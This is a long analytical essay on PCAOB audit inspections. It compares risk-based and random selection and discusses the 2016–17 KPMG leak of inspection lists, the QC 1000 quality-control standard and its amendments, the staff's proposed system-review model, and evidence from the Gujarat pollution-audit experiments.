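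Audits selected for risk seem more likely than randomly selected ones to have serious faults, but not minor ones. In 2024, inspectors found at least one deficiency of any kind, including breaches that do not undermine the audit opinion, in 76% of randomly selected audits and 74% of risk-based selections. In 2023, both figures were 67%. A plausible reason is that a firm can file a form late for any client, but only some clients have an acquisition whose value the auditors could misjudge.

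Some of the gap could come from the PCAOB pooling results across firms. In 2024, the Part I.A rate was 16% at PwC and 60% at BDO, a smaller international network. If random selections make up a larger share of inspections at firms with lower rates, the pooled rate for random selections will be lower even if, within each firm, audits chosen for risk are no more likely to be deficient than those chosen at random. Inspectors may also search harder in an audit they chose because they expected trouble.

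The random results are still the best guide to what is happening across all audits. When the overall deficiency rate rose in 2023, the PCAOB pointed out that the random rate had risen too, from 19% in 2021 to 26% and then 39%, so better targeting of the worst audits could not be the only cause. In 2024, on the later figures, the Part I.A rate halved among random selections but fell only from 40% to 37% among risk-based ones, which suggests that ordinary audits may have improved a lot while difficult ones hardly did.

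This check would be useful for 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) reports that the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8%, from 20% the year before, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports improvement across a broad range of firms. A fall in mostly risk-based results can mean that audits got better, that inspectors became more lenient, or that the inspectors' idea of risk is out of date. A dozen random selections per firm are too few to show which explanation is right for any one firm, though pooling them across firms would help.

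### Whether better targeting prevents more harm

Regulators find faults to prevent harm, but the harm an audit inspection prevents is hard to measure. Researchers have been better able to measure the effect of inspections on pollution and workplace injuries.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the others. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator's staff chose themselves.

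The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the regulator's freedom to choose where they went. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a model in which the regulator sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects them to cut pollution most. They estimated that half the plants could expect less than one inspection a year, while those that looked dirtiest might get ten. In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The researchers did not compare the two regimes directly, so that ratio depends on the model being right. They also concluded that the regulator knew rather little about which plants were polluting, so even poor information was worth using.

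An inspector who can choose which plants to visit can spare a friend or harass a rival. Random selection prevents this, but its supporters should also count what is lost when inspectors can't choose. In Gujarat, the loss seems to have been greater than the gain.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces to inspect at random from lists of those with high injury rates. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces that OSHA selected with similar ones that it did not. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by sending the same number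 of inspectors to those workplaces.

The workplace with the most injuries is not necessarily the one where an inspection would prevent the most. Its injuries may come from work that no inspector can make safe. Likewise, a firm's worst audits might come from a partner who won't change, and an inspection could do more good at an office where people are careless but willing to learn. The PCAOB's Part I.A rates don't show where an inspection would do the most good, because they measure faults found rather than faults prevented.

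The researchers could estimate the benefit of smarter targeting only because OSHA had chosen some workplaces at random. If OSHA had always inspected the workplaces it was most worried about, the inspected and uninspected workplaces would have differed from the start, and nobody could have told how much of any later difference was due to the inspections. Random selection in one period makes it possible to target well in the next.

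### What firms can guess

Auditors don't know for certain which audits inspectors will open, but they can make good guesses. In *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024) studied how auditors treated clients whose audits were more likely to be inspected. They used their earlier model of how the PCAOB selects audits to estimate the inspection risk of each engagement in more than 20,000 company-years from 2010 to 2019.

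Auditors put more effort into clients with higher inspection risk. They were more likely to report a material weakness, meaning a serious flaw in the company's internal controls, and less likely to accept that the company had fixed an old one. The companies were less likely to restate their accounts later. These effects are roughly what the PCAOB would want. But auditors were also more likely to resign from such clients, and they neglected clients with lower inspection risk where their resources were most stretched. This neglect appeared in small offices, which have fewer staff to reassign.

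Companies that are more likely to be inspected also tend to have riskier accounts, so good auditors would work harder on them even without the PCAOB. Christensen and colleagues ran several tests and concluded that auditors respond to the risk of inspection separately from the risk of misstatement, but it is difficult to separate the two completely with historical data. Fewer restatements are also slightly ambiguous evidence, since a company restates only when someone notices an error.

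The University of Kansas reports that Wilkins thinks the benefits of risk-based selection outweigh the costs, and that he criticised the PCAOB's move towards random selection for lacking evidence. The study supports the claim that auditors take more care where they expect inspectors. It is less useful for predicting the effect of a larger random share, because its data end in 2019, before the large increase. More random selection would make difficult audits less likely to be inspected and easy ones more likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much auditors' care changes in each group.

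*How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior* reports an experiment in which inspections made auditors work harder only on higher-risk clients. On lower-risk clients, auditors made worse decisions than they did without inspections, apparently because the prospect of inspection made them anxious. If this also happens in practice, concentrating inspections on risky clients makes other audits somewhat worse as well as leaving them unchecked.

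Outsiders can predict the PCAOB's choices well. Aobdia, Li and colleagues, in *Internet Appendix (IA) For “Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process”*, counted how often PCAOB staff looked up companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, between 2007 and 2016. Companies that had changed auditor drew about 90% more searches than otherwise similar companies, and so did companies with a material weakness. The researchers also modelled which audits the PCAOB inspects. Given one inspected and one uninspected client from a 2016 sample of KPMG's clients, their model would rank the inspected one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model by Christensen and colleagues scored 78% on the same measure, though the two scores are not directly comparable. The 96% may also overstate the first model's accuracy if the researchers fitted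 it to the same clients. Still, an audit partner knows things about the client that neither model includes, so the PCAOB can't rely on its risk-based selections being a surprise.

Predictable selection also limits the benefit of fixing the faults inspectors find. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits* points out that if the faults in the selected audits are unrepresentative, fixing them is unlikely to improve audits across the firm. For example, a firm could correct every fault in its technology and bank audits without improving its audits of ordinary manufacturers.

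But predictability may help when it means that a firm with recent deficiencies faces closer scrutiny. Liu and Matsuno (2026) propose to study this regime in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*. In their model, the chance that the PCAOB reports a deficiency is the chance that the work is deficient multiplied by the intensity of monitoring. If careful work lowers the chance of deficient work from 40% to 10%, and the PCAOB would report half of all deficiencies, care lowers the chance of a reported deficiency from 20% to 5%. It also makes closer scrutiny less likely next time. Liu and Matsuno plan to estimate how much auditors value each benefit, and to compare this regime with one that treats every firm alike.

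How a firm responds to risk-based selection depends on whether it can change the feature that attracts inspectors. It can improve its own record by doing better audits, but if a client attracts inspectors because it is a bank, the firm can only drop the client or move staff to it from clients less likely to be inspected.

### When to announce what will be checked

If firms can guess some of the selections anyway, the PCAOB might consider announcing them. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) showed that announcing selections is sometimes better than keeping them secret.

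Lazear, an American economist, began with police who can watch only some stretches of road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they weigh the benefit of speeding against the fine multiplied by the chance of meeting an officer. Secrecy therefore makes drivers slow down everywhere if there are many police or the fines are large. Otherwise it makes nobody slow down, and announcing the locations is better because it makes at least some roads safe. Lazear applied the same reasoning to schools. Pupils who find learning hard may study only if they know what will be in the exam, while stronger pupils will study the whole subject if they don't know.

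For audits, let V be what a team gains by cutting corners, K what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance of inspection. If selections are secret, a team works carefully when pK is greater than V. If inspectors announce them before the audit, the teams on the list work carefully when K is greater than V, and the rest cut corners. With 64 inspections among 1,000 audits, p is 6.4%, so there are three cases:

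- If K is more than about 16 times V, secrecy makes all 1,000 teams careful.
- If K is between V and 16 times V, secrecy makes none of them careful, and an announcement makes 64 careful.
- If K is less than V, neither policy works.

If inspectors miss half of all bad audits, the expected penalty halves, so secrecy would then require K to be more than 31 times V.

Real teams differ in how much they gain by cutting corners. Let F(x) be the share of corner-cutting teams that an expected penalty of x would deter. Secrecy deters F(pK) of them, and an announcement deters pF(K). If certain inspection would deter every team, secrecy deters more teams than an announcement as long as a 6.4% chance of inspection deters more than 6.4% of them. That condition is fairly easy to meet, which suggests that an inspectorate should usually keep its selections secret unless its penalties are so weak that a small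 risk of them deters almost nobody.

The penalty for a bad inspection is partly public embarrassment. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the PCAOB is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish a report on each inspection, in its case of public company auditors. But those reports don't name the clients, so most of the embarrassment falls on the firm as a whole. A partner may suffer only if the firm takes the inspection into account in pay and promotion.

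Lazear's model deals with behaviour and leaves out measurement, which is a serious omission for a second-tier overseer. If teams know in advance that inspectors will open their audits, they will do careful work on those 64 files, and inspectors will learn nothing from them about the other 936. An inspectorate that announces its selections therefore cannot estimate the firm's fault rate, even where the announcement makes the firm work more carefully.

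The PCAOB announces its inspection priorities but also selects some audits at random. It published its priorities for 2024 inspections in December 2023, before auditors had signed most of the opinions it would inspect, and in 2024 it emphasised regional banks, mergers and technology companies with complicated revenue. Auditors of such clients had warning that inspection was more likely, though not certain, and random selection meant that other audits could still be inspected. Announcing a topic can also help firms that make honest mistakes by showing them where they tend to go wrong.

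### The KPMG leak

KPMG obtained the PCAOB's actual lists of audits to inspect. The firm had done badly in PCAOB inspections, with about twice as many inspection comments as its competitors in 2014. According to US prosecutors and a 2019 SEC order, people at KPMG then set out to learn what inspectors would look at. Brian Sweet left the PCAOB to become a KPMG partner in 2015 and brought confidential material, including that year's list. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee, passed him information and later joined KPMG. In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, leaked the 2016 list.

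By then, KPMG had signed its opinions on most of the companies on the list. But an audit firm had 45 days after releasing its report to put together the final file, and for some of the listed audits that period had not ended. Senior KPMG partners arranged secret new reviews of those audits. Staff strengthened the work papers, found some deficiencies and in some cases did audit work that the team had not done before the firm signed. The inspectors would therefore see a better file than the one KPMG had when it signed its opinion.

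KPMG's behavior closely fits the middle case in Lazear's model. The firm did the missing work when it knew inspectors were coming, but the possibility of an inspection had not been enough. This doesn't show that the PCAOB should have announced its list. In the model, the driver slows down before reaching the police, but in 2016 KPMG learned of the selections after investors already had its opinions, so the extra work mostly improved the paperwork.

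Wada leaked selections again in early 2017, at a time of year when auditors of many large companies are still finishing their work. This was closer to the kind of announcement Lazear had in mind, because a warned team could still improve the audit itself. An inspectorate that announces its selections knows that those files are unrepresentative, but only KPMG knew about this leak, so the PCAOB would have gone on treating the files as evidence of how the firm normally worked.

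The scheme came out that February because a KPMG partner who had received advance word of an inspection reported it. The firm's lawyers investigated, KPMG told the PCAOB and the SEC, and in April it announced the departure of five partners, including the head of its audit practice, and one other employee. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. Inspectors had not uncovered the leak by reading files, and it is hard to see how they could have, since the secret reviews were meant to make the files look sound.

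The PCAOB has since shortened the time firms have to complete their audit files from 45 days to 14, beginning with larger firms' audits of financial years that started on or after 15 December 2024. PCAOB staff say that this gives firms less opportunity to alter files improperly. An inspectorate could go further by drawing its random selections only after the firm has closed its files. There would be no list to leak before the draw, and anyone who used a later leak to improve a file would have to break the rules on altering it. Risk-based selections are harder to protect this way, because inspectors need time to study the companies, and auditors can guess many of the names anyway.

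## Reviewing quality-control systems instead of the work

Process review is attractive mainly because a firm's rules for choosing clients, assigning staff and checking work affect every audit it does, including those inspectors will never open, whereas a file review covers only one. But inspectors who find good rules still have to infer that the rules produce good audits, and that inference can fail at several points.

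### Three tests of a control

A control is a routine that should prevent or catch a fault. A test of its design checks whether it would deal with the risk if everyone followed it. A test of implementation checks whether the firm has put it in place. A test of operation checks whether people followed it throughout the period, and well enough for it to have an effect.

Suppose a firm has a control for accepting clients. A partner who wants to accept a new client must research the client's managers and fill in a risk questionnaire. If the score is high, a second partner from another office must approve the client. The firm accepted 200 clients this year.

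Inspectors test the design by reading the rule and looking for ways a bad client could get past it. They might find flaws that careful form-filling would not fix, such as a questionnaire that covers the client's honesty but not whether the firm has enough trained staff for the audit, or a second partner whose bonus depends on the firm's growth.

Reviewers test implementation by following one client from the first meeting to the signed approval and asking staff to show them each step. They may discover that one office still uses an old form, but they learn little about the other 199 cases from a single one.

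To test operation, inspectors might draw 25 of the 200 acceptances at random and check that approval came before the work began and that the answers on the form agree with public information about the company. If all 25 are in order, up to 21 of the 200 could still have gone wrong, at 95% confidence. A dated signature is also weak evidence that the second partner thought about the client. If that partner approved every high-scoring client, the firm's partners may propose only good ones, or the approval may be a formality. To find out which, inspectors would have to investigate some of the clients.

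A control can do well on one test and badly on another. The authorities described the procedure for risky clients at Adelphia as in place but ineffective. Staff can also operate a badly designed control flawlessly all year without it doing any good.

### From a sound system to sound audits

Written out, the inference from system to work looks like this:

1. The firm's system covers the main risks to its audits.
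2. The system operates as the firm describes it.
3. A system that covers the main risks and operates as described produces mostly sound audits.
4. So an audit that nobody inspected is probably sound.

The first premise is doubtful because the firm itself draws up the list of risks. It will usually include familiar risks, but it has a motive to overlook those that come with profitable growth. Risks also change. An office that starts using an AI tool to read contracts can make new kinds of errors, which last year's risk assessment may not cover. Inspectors can help because they visit many firms and can compare the firms' lists.

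The second premise rests largely on the firm's own records. In May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from practising before it. The SEC had found audit failures and fabricated documents that affected more than 1,500 filings, according to the National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports*. One former client, NEXT-ChemX, filed its 2024 accounts without an audit opinion and added one from its replacement auditor only in September 2026. A firm that fabricates audit documents can fabricate quality-control documents too. Fabrication on this scale is presumably rare, but a questionnaire filled in after the real decision misleads an inspector in the same way, and the person filling it in may not think of it as lying.

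The third premise is that better quality-control systems cause better audits. Much of an audit depends on judgement, for example about whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans. Staff may judge wrongly even if the firm trains them, gives them time and has a second partner read the result. The natural way to test the premise is to read audits and see whether firms with better systems do fewer bad ones. An inspectorate that gave up file reviews would therefore lose its best means of checking whether system reviews work.

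Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker for some audits than for others, because faults are more likely to get past a working system when the client is unusual or a senior person overrides the control. The conclusion may therefore be reasonable for an ordinary manufacturer but unreasonable for a client that the firm's managing partner brought in personally.

An inspector who is 90% sure of each of the three premises should be only 73% sure that all three are true, if the doubts about them are unrelated.

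Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of all firms are careful and do 5% of their audits badly, while the other half are careless and do 30% badly. Suppose also that a system review passes 90% of the careful firms and 40% of the careless ones, because careless firms can write good manuals. If a firm passes, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to 69%. If inspectors instead open ten of its audits at random and find them all sound, the chance rises to about 95%. To give as much assurance, the system review would have to pass only about 4% of careless firms.

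These numbers are invented, and they overstate the value of file reviews by assuming that inspectors recognise every bad audit. If inspectors miss half of them, ten clean files raise the chance to only 80%, and a system review would match that if it passed 23% of careless firms. That standard is less demanding, but still hard for a review to meet when it depends so much on the firm's own documents.

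The comparison also concerns only the value of a clean result. Inspectors often learn more from finding a fault in the system than from finding a bad file, because the firm can correct the fault for all its clients at once.

### QC 1000

From 15 December 2026, a standard called QC 1000 requires US audit firms to evaluate their own quality-control systems every year. Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves A New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* reports that it replaces standards the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote almost 30 years ago, before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) existed. The PCAOB (2024) describes QC 1000 as an "integrated, risk-based standard" that mandates quality objectives and key processes for all firms.

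QC 1000 has eight components. Two are processes that serve the whole system: risk assessment, and monitoring and remediation. The other six cover governance and leadership, ethics and independence, acceptance and continuance of engagements, engagement performance, resources, and information and communication. For each of the six, the firm starts from quality objectives, identifies what could prevent it from meeting them, and adopts "quality responses", which are mostly controls. In client acceptance, for example, an objective might be to take on only work the firm can do competently, a risk might be that sales grow faster than staff, and a response might be to require a count of available staff hours before anyone approves a new client.

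Once a year the firm evaluates whether its system is effective and reports its conclusion to the PCAOB on *Form QC*. The form also identifies the people responsible for the system and includes their certification. Certifying gives them a reason to ask awkward questions before signing, but it does not make the evaluation independent, because the firm still decides what its risks are, tests its own controls and judges the results.

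The SEC (2024) approved the standard in September 2024, and firms were to apply it from December 2025, with first evaluations as of 30 September 2026. The PCAOB then postponed it by a year (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 the Board reopened parts of it for a month of public comment (PCAOB, 2026), and it adopted amendments on 9 September. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. They change the standard for firms; the new method of inspecting firms is still only a proposal, despite that article's title. The approval came six weeks before the effective date, which did not move, as Prickett (2026) points out in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

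Some of the amendments in PCAOB (2026) are administrative. Firms may choose the date of their annual evaluation, and they keep the documents for five years instead of seven. Registered firms that do no relevant work no longer have to design a quality-control system for it.

Other changes affect how much inspectors can learn from reviewing the system. The original standard required a firm that found a deficiency in one audit to consider whether similar ones existed elsewhere. The firm now has to do so only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an unsupported or inappropriate conclusion. The old rule might have been very expensive, because PCAOB inspectors found some deficiency in about three quarters of the audits they reviewed in 2024. But minor deficiencies with a shared cause are an early warning, and firms now have less reason to follow them up. Firms may also take other controls into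 account before deciding that a failed control is a deficiency. This is sensible if the other controls work, so inspectors who accept this reasoning will need to test those controls too.

### The outside quality-control function

In its most disputed amendment to QC 1000, the Board dropped the requirement for an "external quality control function". The version the SEC first approved had required firms with more than 100 public company clients to fill this role with one or more outsiders who could exercise independent judgement about the firm's quality-control system.

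Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the function, while the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep it. The Board voted unanimously to drop it. The official reason for dropping it everywhere was that "the implementation concerns apply equally to all firms". One Board member, quoted in Accounting Today, said the Board should at least have kept the function for firms with more than 500 such clients, and doubted that the costs would be significant for firms of that size. Five firms are that large, and the companies they audit account for about 82% of US market value.

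This is a fair point, because the largest firms could easily afford one or two outsiders, and a faulty system is most dangerous in a firm of that size. But the outsiders might have achieved little. The firm would have appointed them, and someone with a few days a month and no staff would have relied on the firm's own summaries. The requirement never took effect, so there is no evidence from experience.

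Other objections to QC 1000 were about speed and cost. In *SEC as EQCF*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2024) accepted that audit deficiency rates were troublingly high and that the old standards needed replacing, but thought getting the new one right would have taken more time and more pointed questions. The Center for Audit Quality, in its *Letter to the PCAOB on QC1000 Implementation Experience and Costs* (2026), supported the project but pressed for closer alignment with international standards and for rules that suit firms of all sizes.

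### The staff's model for inspections

QC 1000 sets requirements for firms' quality-control systems. In summer 2026, PCAOB staff prepared discussion slides for the Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside experts that the PCAOB launched in May. The slides suggest how inspectors might review firms' systems. The Board has not adopted the staff's model.

Inspectors would begin by assessing the firm's overall risk. The staff group the risk factors under four headings: the firm's clients, its people and governance, the apparent effectiveness of its quality-control system, and external signals. The factors include staff turnover, private-equity ownership, growth in consulting relative to audit fees, restatements by clients, and reports by short sellers, who profit when a company's shares fall.

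Next, inspectors would read a basic set of documents, including the firm's risk assessment and its conclusion about its own system. They would then test "key controls", a list that the PCAOB would set. The staff expect it to cover the use of AI, client acceptance, independence, training, staff assignments and workload. The assessed risk of the firm would determine how much testing follows:

| | Firm with lower risks | Firm with higher risks |
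|---|---|---|
| Controls tested | Key controls, smaller sample | Key controls and others chosen for risk, larger sample |
| Use of the firm's own tests | Allowed, with some re-performance | Not allowed |
| Testing some controls only in some years | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Ordinary engagement reviews, firm inspected every year | 10–25 | 25–60 |
| Ordinary engagement reviews, firm inspected every three years | 1–5 | 1–10 |

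Inspectors would add targeted engagements in every case, and would open further files to test the key controls.

The PCAOB staff label the ordinary reviews "random, traditional", so it is unclear whether all of them would be random. This matters because if inspectors cut the number of reviews at each Big Four firm from the present 64, but chose 25 at random instead of about a dozen, they would probably catch fewer bad audits but estimate the firm's fault rate better.

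A weakness of the model is that the risk factors used to decide how closely to inspect a firm include the firm's own annual evaluation and internal monitoring results. A firm that reports a healthy system may therefore get fewer independent tests of that system. External signals are a partial safeguard, but they include the firm's past inspection results. The low deficiency rates of 2025 may partly reflect more lenient inspectors, but they would still count in favour of lighter inspection later.

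Timing is a practical difficulty. The staff give the example of an inspection with a cutoff of 31 August. A firm that evaluates its system as of 31 March files its report on 30 May, in time for that inspection. A firm that chooses 30 September files on 29 November, so inspectors can use the report only in the next round. At the second firm, they would judge a new batch of audits partly on an old description of the system.

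The slides also describe future AI systems that would carry out the first pass of an inspection, after which people would follow up and finalise the results. That is some way off. The staff estimate that about 90% of the inspection programme's data is unstructured, mainly in Word and Excel files, and the AI tools they introduced in June 2026 were pilots for tasks such as drafting comments to firms.

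### Grading what inspectors find

A defect in a control may not have damaged any audit yet, so inspectors need some way to decide whether it matters. The staff suggest combining the impact of the defect with the likelihood that it affects other engagements or other parts of the system:

| Combined rating | Impact and likelihood that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Severe | Both are high |
| High | One is high and the other moderate |
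| Moderate | Both are moderate, or one is high and the other low |
| Low | Both are low, or one is moderate and the other low |

In the staff's example, an overall rating of moderate or above counts as a quality-control deficiency. Suppose one office skipped the second partner's approval for a single risky client. An inspector might rate the impact high and the likelihood of wider effects low, which gives an overall rating of moderate and therefore a deficiency. If the inspector rated the impact moderate instead, the overall rating would be low and there would be no deficiency. The staff admit that such ratings are "inherently judgmental" and hope that standard factors will make them more consistent.

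Inspectors would then look for the root cause, decide whether the problem is isolated or systemic, and choose one of three grades for the report. Deficiencies that are both severe and pervasive get "critical improvement required", those that are only one of the two get "improvement required", and the rest get "no or limited improvement".

The staff would grade individual audits on a similar scale, with "audit failure" at the top, and would drop the present Part I categories. Some findings that now go into Part I.A would count as audit failures and others as less serious. The new audit failure rate would therefore be lower than the old Part I.A rate even if audit quality had not changed.

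### Logothetis's case and the Marcum example

Logothetis argued for the change in June 2026. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes him as saying that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements". He thinks the present reliance on a few audits is a poor way of "protecting investors at scale". He also said inspectors might sometimes open more files than they do now, though in different ways.

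His example was Marcum, an audit firm that the SEC and the PCAOB sanctioned in 2023. Marcum had become a leading auditor of special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from investors and then look for a business to buy. According to the SEC, the firm more than tripled its number of public company clients in three years. The regulators alleged quality-control failures across the firm, partly because it had grown faster than its capacity. These failures showed up in individual audits as poor supervision, documentation, risk assessment and review.

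Marcum's SPAC audits are a good example of faults with a common cause. An inspector who read the audits one at a time could have found a different fault in each, and Marcum could have fixed them all and still accepted clients it didn't have the staff for. Comparing the number of clients with the number of staff could have revealed the danger before the firm signed most of those audits. The strongest reason to review systems is that the review can come early enough to prevent bad audits, whereas file reviews come after investors have relied on them.

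But the Marcum example doesn't show that file reviews would have missed the problem. The SEC reported violations in 25% to 50% of the firm's audits reviewed, depending on the auditing standard. If a quarter of a firm's audits are bad, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one bad audit. The regulators also relied on faults in individual audits to show that the quality-control system had failed. Without those faults, they would have had evidence only that the firm was growing very fast, which is not an offence.

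Objections to the new model are mostly about taking it too far. An inspector who reads a file can sometimes prove that the firm lacked evidence for its opinion, while one who reads a staffing policy is more likely to argue with the firm about whether the policy is adequate. Firms are also good at producing policies, but even an excellent manual does not restore the deterrent lost when inspectors review fewer files and a partner who cuts corners is less likely to be caught. The staff seem aware of the risk, since they ask their advisers whether inspectors need to test the operation of controls independently, and how inspectors could justify relying on a firm's tests. The answers will largely determine whether the model makes inspections more thorough or mainly reduces their cost.

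### Secret criticisms and slow remedies

Shifting inspections towards quality-control systems would also make more inspection findings secret, at least for a time. This is because the PCAOB must keep its quality-control criticisms confidential unless the firm fails to correct them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

Investors wait longer than the 12 months a firm has to address criticisms. In the staff's timeline for an inspection of audits of 2024 accounts, inspectors do the work between April and August 2025, the report is dated 31 March 2026, and the firm has until 31 March 2027 to address the criticisms. The PCAOB then judges the remedy, which has historically taken between four months and three years. Investors would thus learn of an uncorrected weakness in July 2027 at the earliest and perhaps as late as March 2030, more than five years after the date of the accounts. The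 firm can also ask the SEC to review the decision. The staff now propose a target of four to nine months for the PCAOB's review of the remedy.

In the meantime, investors cannot tell why a firm has no published criticisms. It may have received none, may have corrected them, may still be within its 12 months or may be waiting for a decision. Even a favourable decision does not mean the firm has completely and permanently cured the defect, as the PCAOB explained when it described this process in 2006.

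Defenders of secrecy argue that it gives firms a reason to act. A firm that can keep a criticism private by correcting it may spend money on the correction, whereas one that has already been publicly embarrassed has less to gain. Firms may also speak more frankly to inspectors if criticisms can stay private. This is plausible, but the incentive weakens if firms can't tell what the Board will accept, and firms have complained that they can't. The staff have responded with guidelines, case studies and regular contact. They hold a call with the firm within a month of the report, discuss root causes after three to six months, and discuss planned remedies after six to nine.

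The new model could also accidentally reveal some of what the PCAOB keeps secret. Inspection reports include the number of audits inspectors reviewed, which has been the same for each Big Four firm. If that number depended on risk, a reader who saw 20 reviews at one firm and 55 at another could guess what the PCAOB thought of their systems. The staff have asked their advisers whether this is a concern.

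The United Kingdom shows that system reviews can be more open. Its regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published findings on the largest firms' quality-control systems along with its gradings of their audits. UK firms have worked under a standard similar to QC 1000 since December 2022, and the FRC has recently begun reforming its supervision to put more weight on their systems. The PCAOB is moving in the same direction, but UK firms and inspectors have had several more years to learn how such systems work in practice.

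### Power's critique

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, attacked the idea behind system reviews in *The Audit Society* (1997). The book is mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor who visits a hospital usually can't judge the surgery, but can check whether the hospital sets targets, keeps records and reviews its own performance. Power called this kind of checking the "control of control".

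In his account, checking the system can gradually replace knowledge of the work. The hospital produces the records it needs for an auditor to check. The auditor finds them in order and reports that the system is sound, and the public takes this as a statement about the surgery, which no outsider has examined. It is hard to tell whether such an audit is worth anything, because thorough and empty audits result in the same certificate. When a scandal exposes a problem, people tend to demand more audits of the same kind.

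Power thought this could fail in two ways, which he called decoupling and colonisation. Decoupling happens when the organisation sets up a compliance department to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Colonisation happens when the checks do affect the work, and people start to do whatever looks good in the records. With the client acceptance control, decoupling might mean that a junior employee completes the questionnaire after the partners have agreed the deal. Colonisation might mean that the partners start to prefer clients with tidy answers to clients they understand.

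One reply is that Power's evidence did not support so broad a claim. In 2000 Christopher Humphrey and David Owen, two British accounting academics, questioned whether much of what he described was auditing at all, rather than part of a wider fashion for measuring performance. Records produced for an auditor can also be useful to the organisation itself. A firm that has to count staff hours before it accepts a client may discover that it has too few.

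There is some evidence that requirements of this kind can change results. In 2007 the environmental economist Lori Bennear published a comparison of US manufacturing plants in states that did and did not require them to plan how they would prevent pollution. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more, although regulators mostly left the content of the plans to them. This finding counts against the view that system requirements are only ritual. But Bennear could measure the effect because the plants also had to report their releases. Nobody could have told from the plans alone which ones were useful.

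Auditors may test a company's internal controls and, if the controls are good, do less direct checking of its figures. For significant accounts, PCAOB standards still require some direct tests, however good the controls appear. The same rule would suit an inspectorate. It could review fewer audit files at a firm with a convincing quality-control system, but it would always review enough to find out whether the system was producing sound audits. Ten to 25 random reviews at a large firm would provide a rough check. A lower-risk firm on the three-year cycle might get only one ordinary review, and a single clean file rules out only a fault rate above 95%, at 95% confidence.

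## Whether inspection changes the work that is never inspected

Through detection, inspectors find a fault in an audit and can get the firm to repair it, which improves only the audits they inspect. They used to inspect around 50 to 55 audits a year at each of the largest US firms, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) puts the total at about 1,000 audits per firm. If inspection worked only through detection, about 95% of audits would be unchanged.

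Inspection can change uninspected work through deterrence or learning. Deterrence works when a team is careful because inspectors might open its file. This effect begins before the inspectors arrive and should fade if they stop coming. A firm learns when it discovers through an inspection that it has been doing something wrong and corrects it in its other audits. Learning begins only after the inspection, but it can improve even audits that the inspectors have no power to open.

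### When the threat is large enough

In Lazear's model, secret inspections deter a team if p, the chance of inspection, times K, the loss if caught, exceeds V, the gain from cutting corners. Because inspectors also miss some poor work, the full condition is

p × r × K > V,

where r is the chance that they recognise poor work when they open the file.

Suppose a team can save $20,000 of staff time by skipping a test. If inspectors open 5% of audits and recognise half the poor work they see, the team has a 2.5% chance of being caught. It will do the test only if being caught would cost it more than $800,000, or 40 times what it saves. If the firm signs closer to 300 audits a year, as the letter in The CPA Journal implies, inspectors open about 17% of them and that threshold falls to about $235,000, which is still a large sum for one skipped test.

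A small outside sample can still have a large effect by making the firm police itself. A team will probably escape inspection this year, but a large firm is certain to be inspected. If the firm lets its share of bad audits rise from 10% to 20%, it can expect 50 random inspections to produce five findings instead of two or three, so its managers have a reason to watch their teams. If the firm's own reviewers open another 20% of audits at random and also recognise half the poor work among them, the team's chance of being caught by someone rises to about 12%, and a loss of $163,000 is enough to deter it.

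A firm can learn from inspections without being penalized, as long as inspectors find the fault. If a faulty template spoils one audit in ten, 50 random inspections have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once, even if inspectors miss half the bad audits they open. The firm can then correct the template for every client.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best direct test of these ideas comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator.

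The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants that reported a payment under this system paid an average of 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At such low fees, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

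- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
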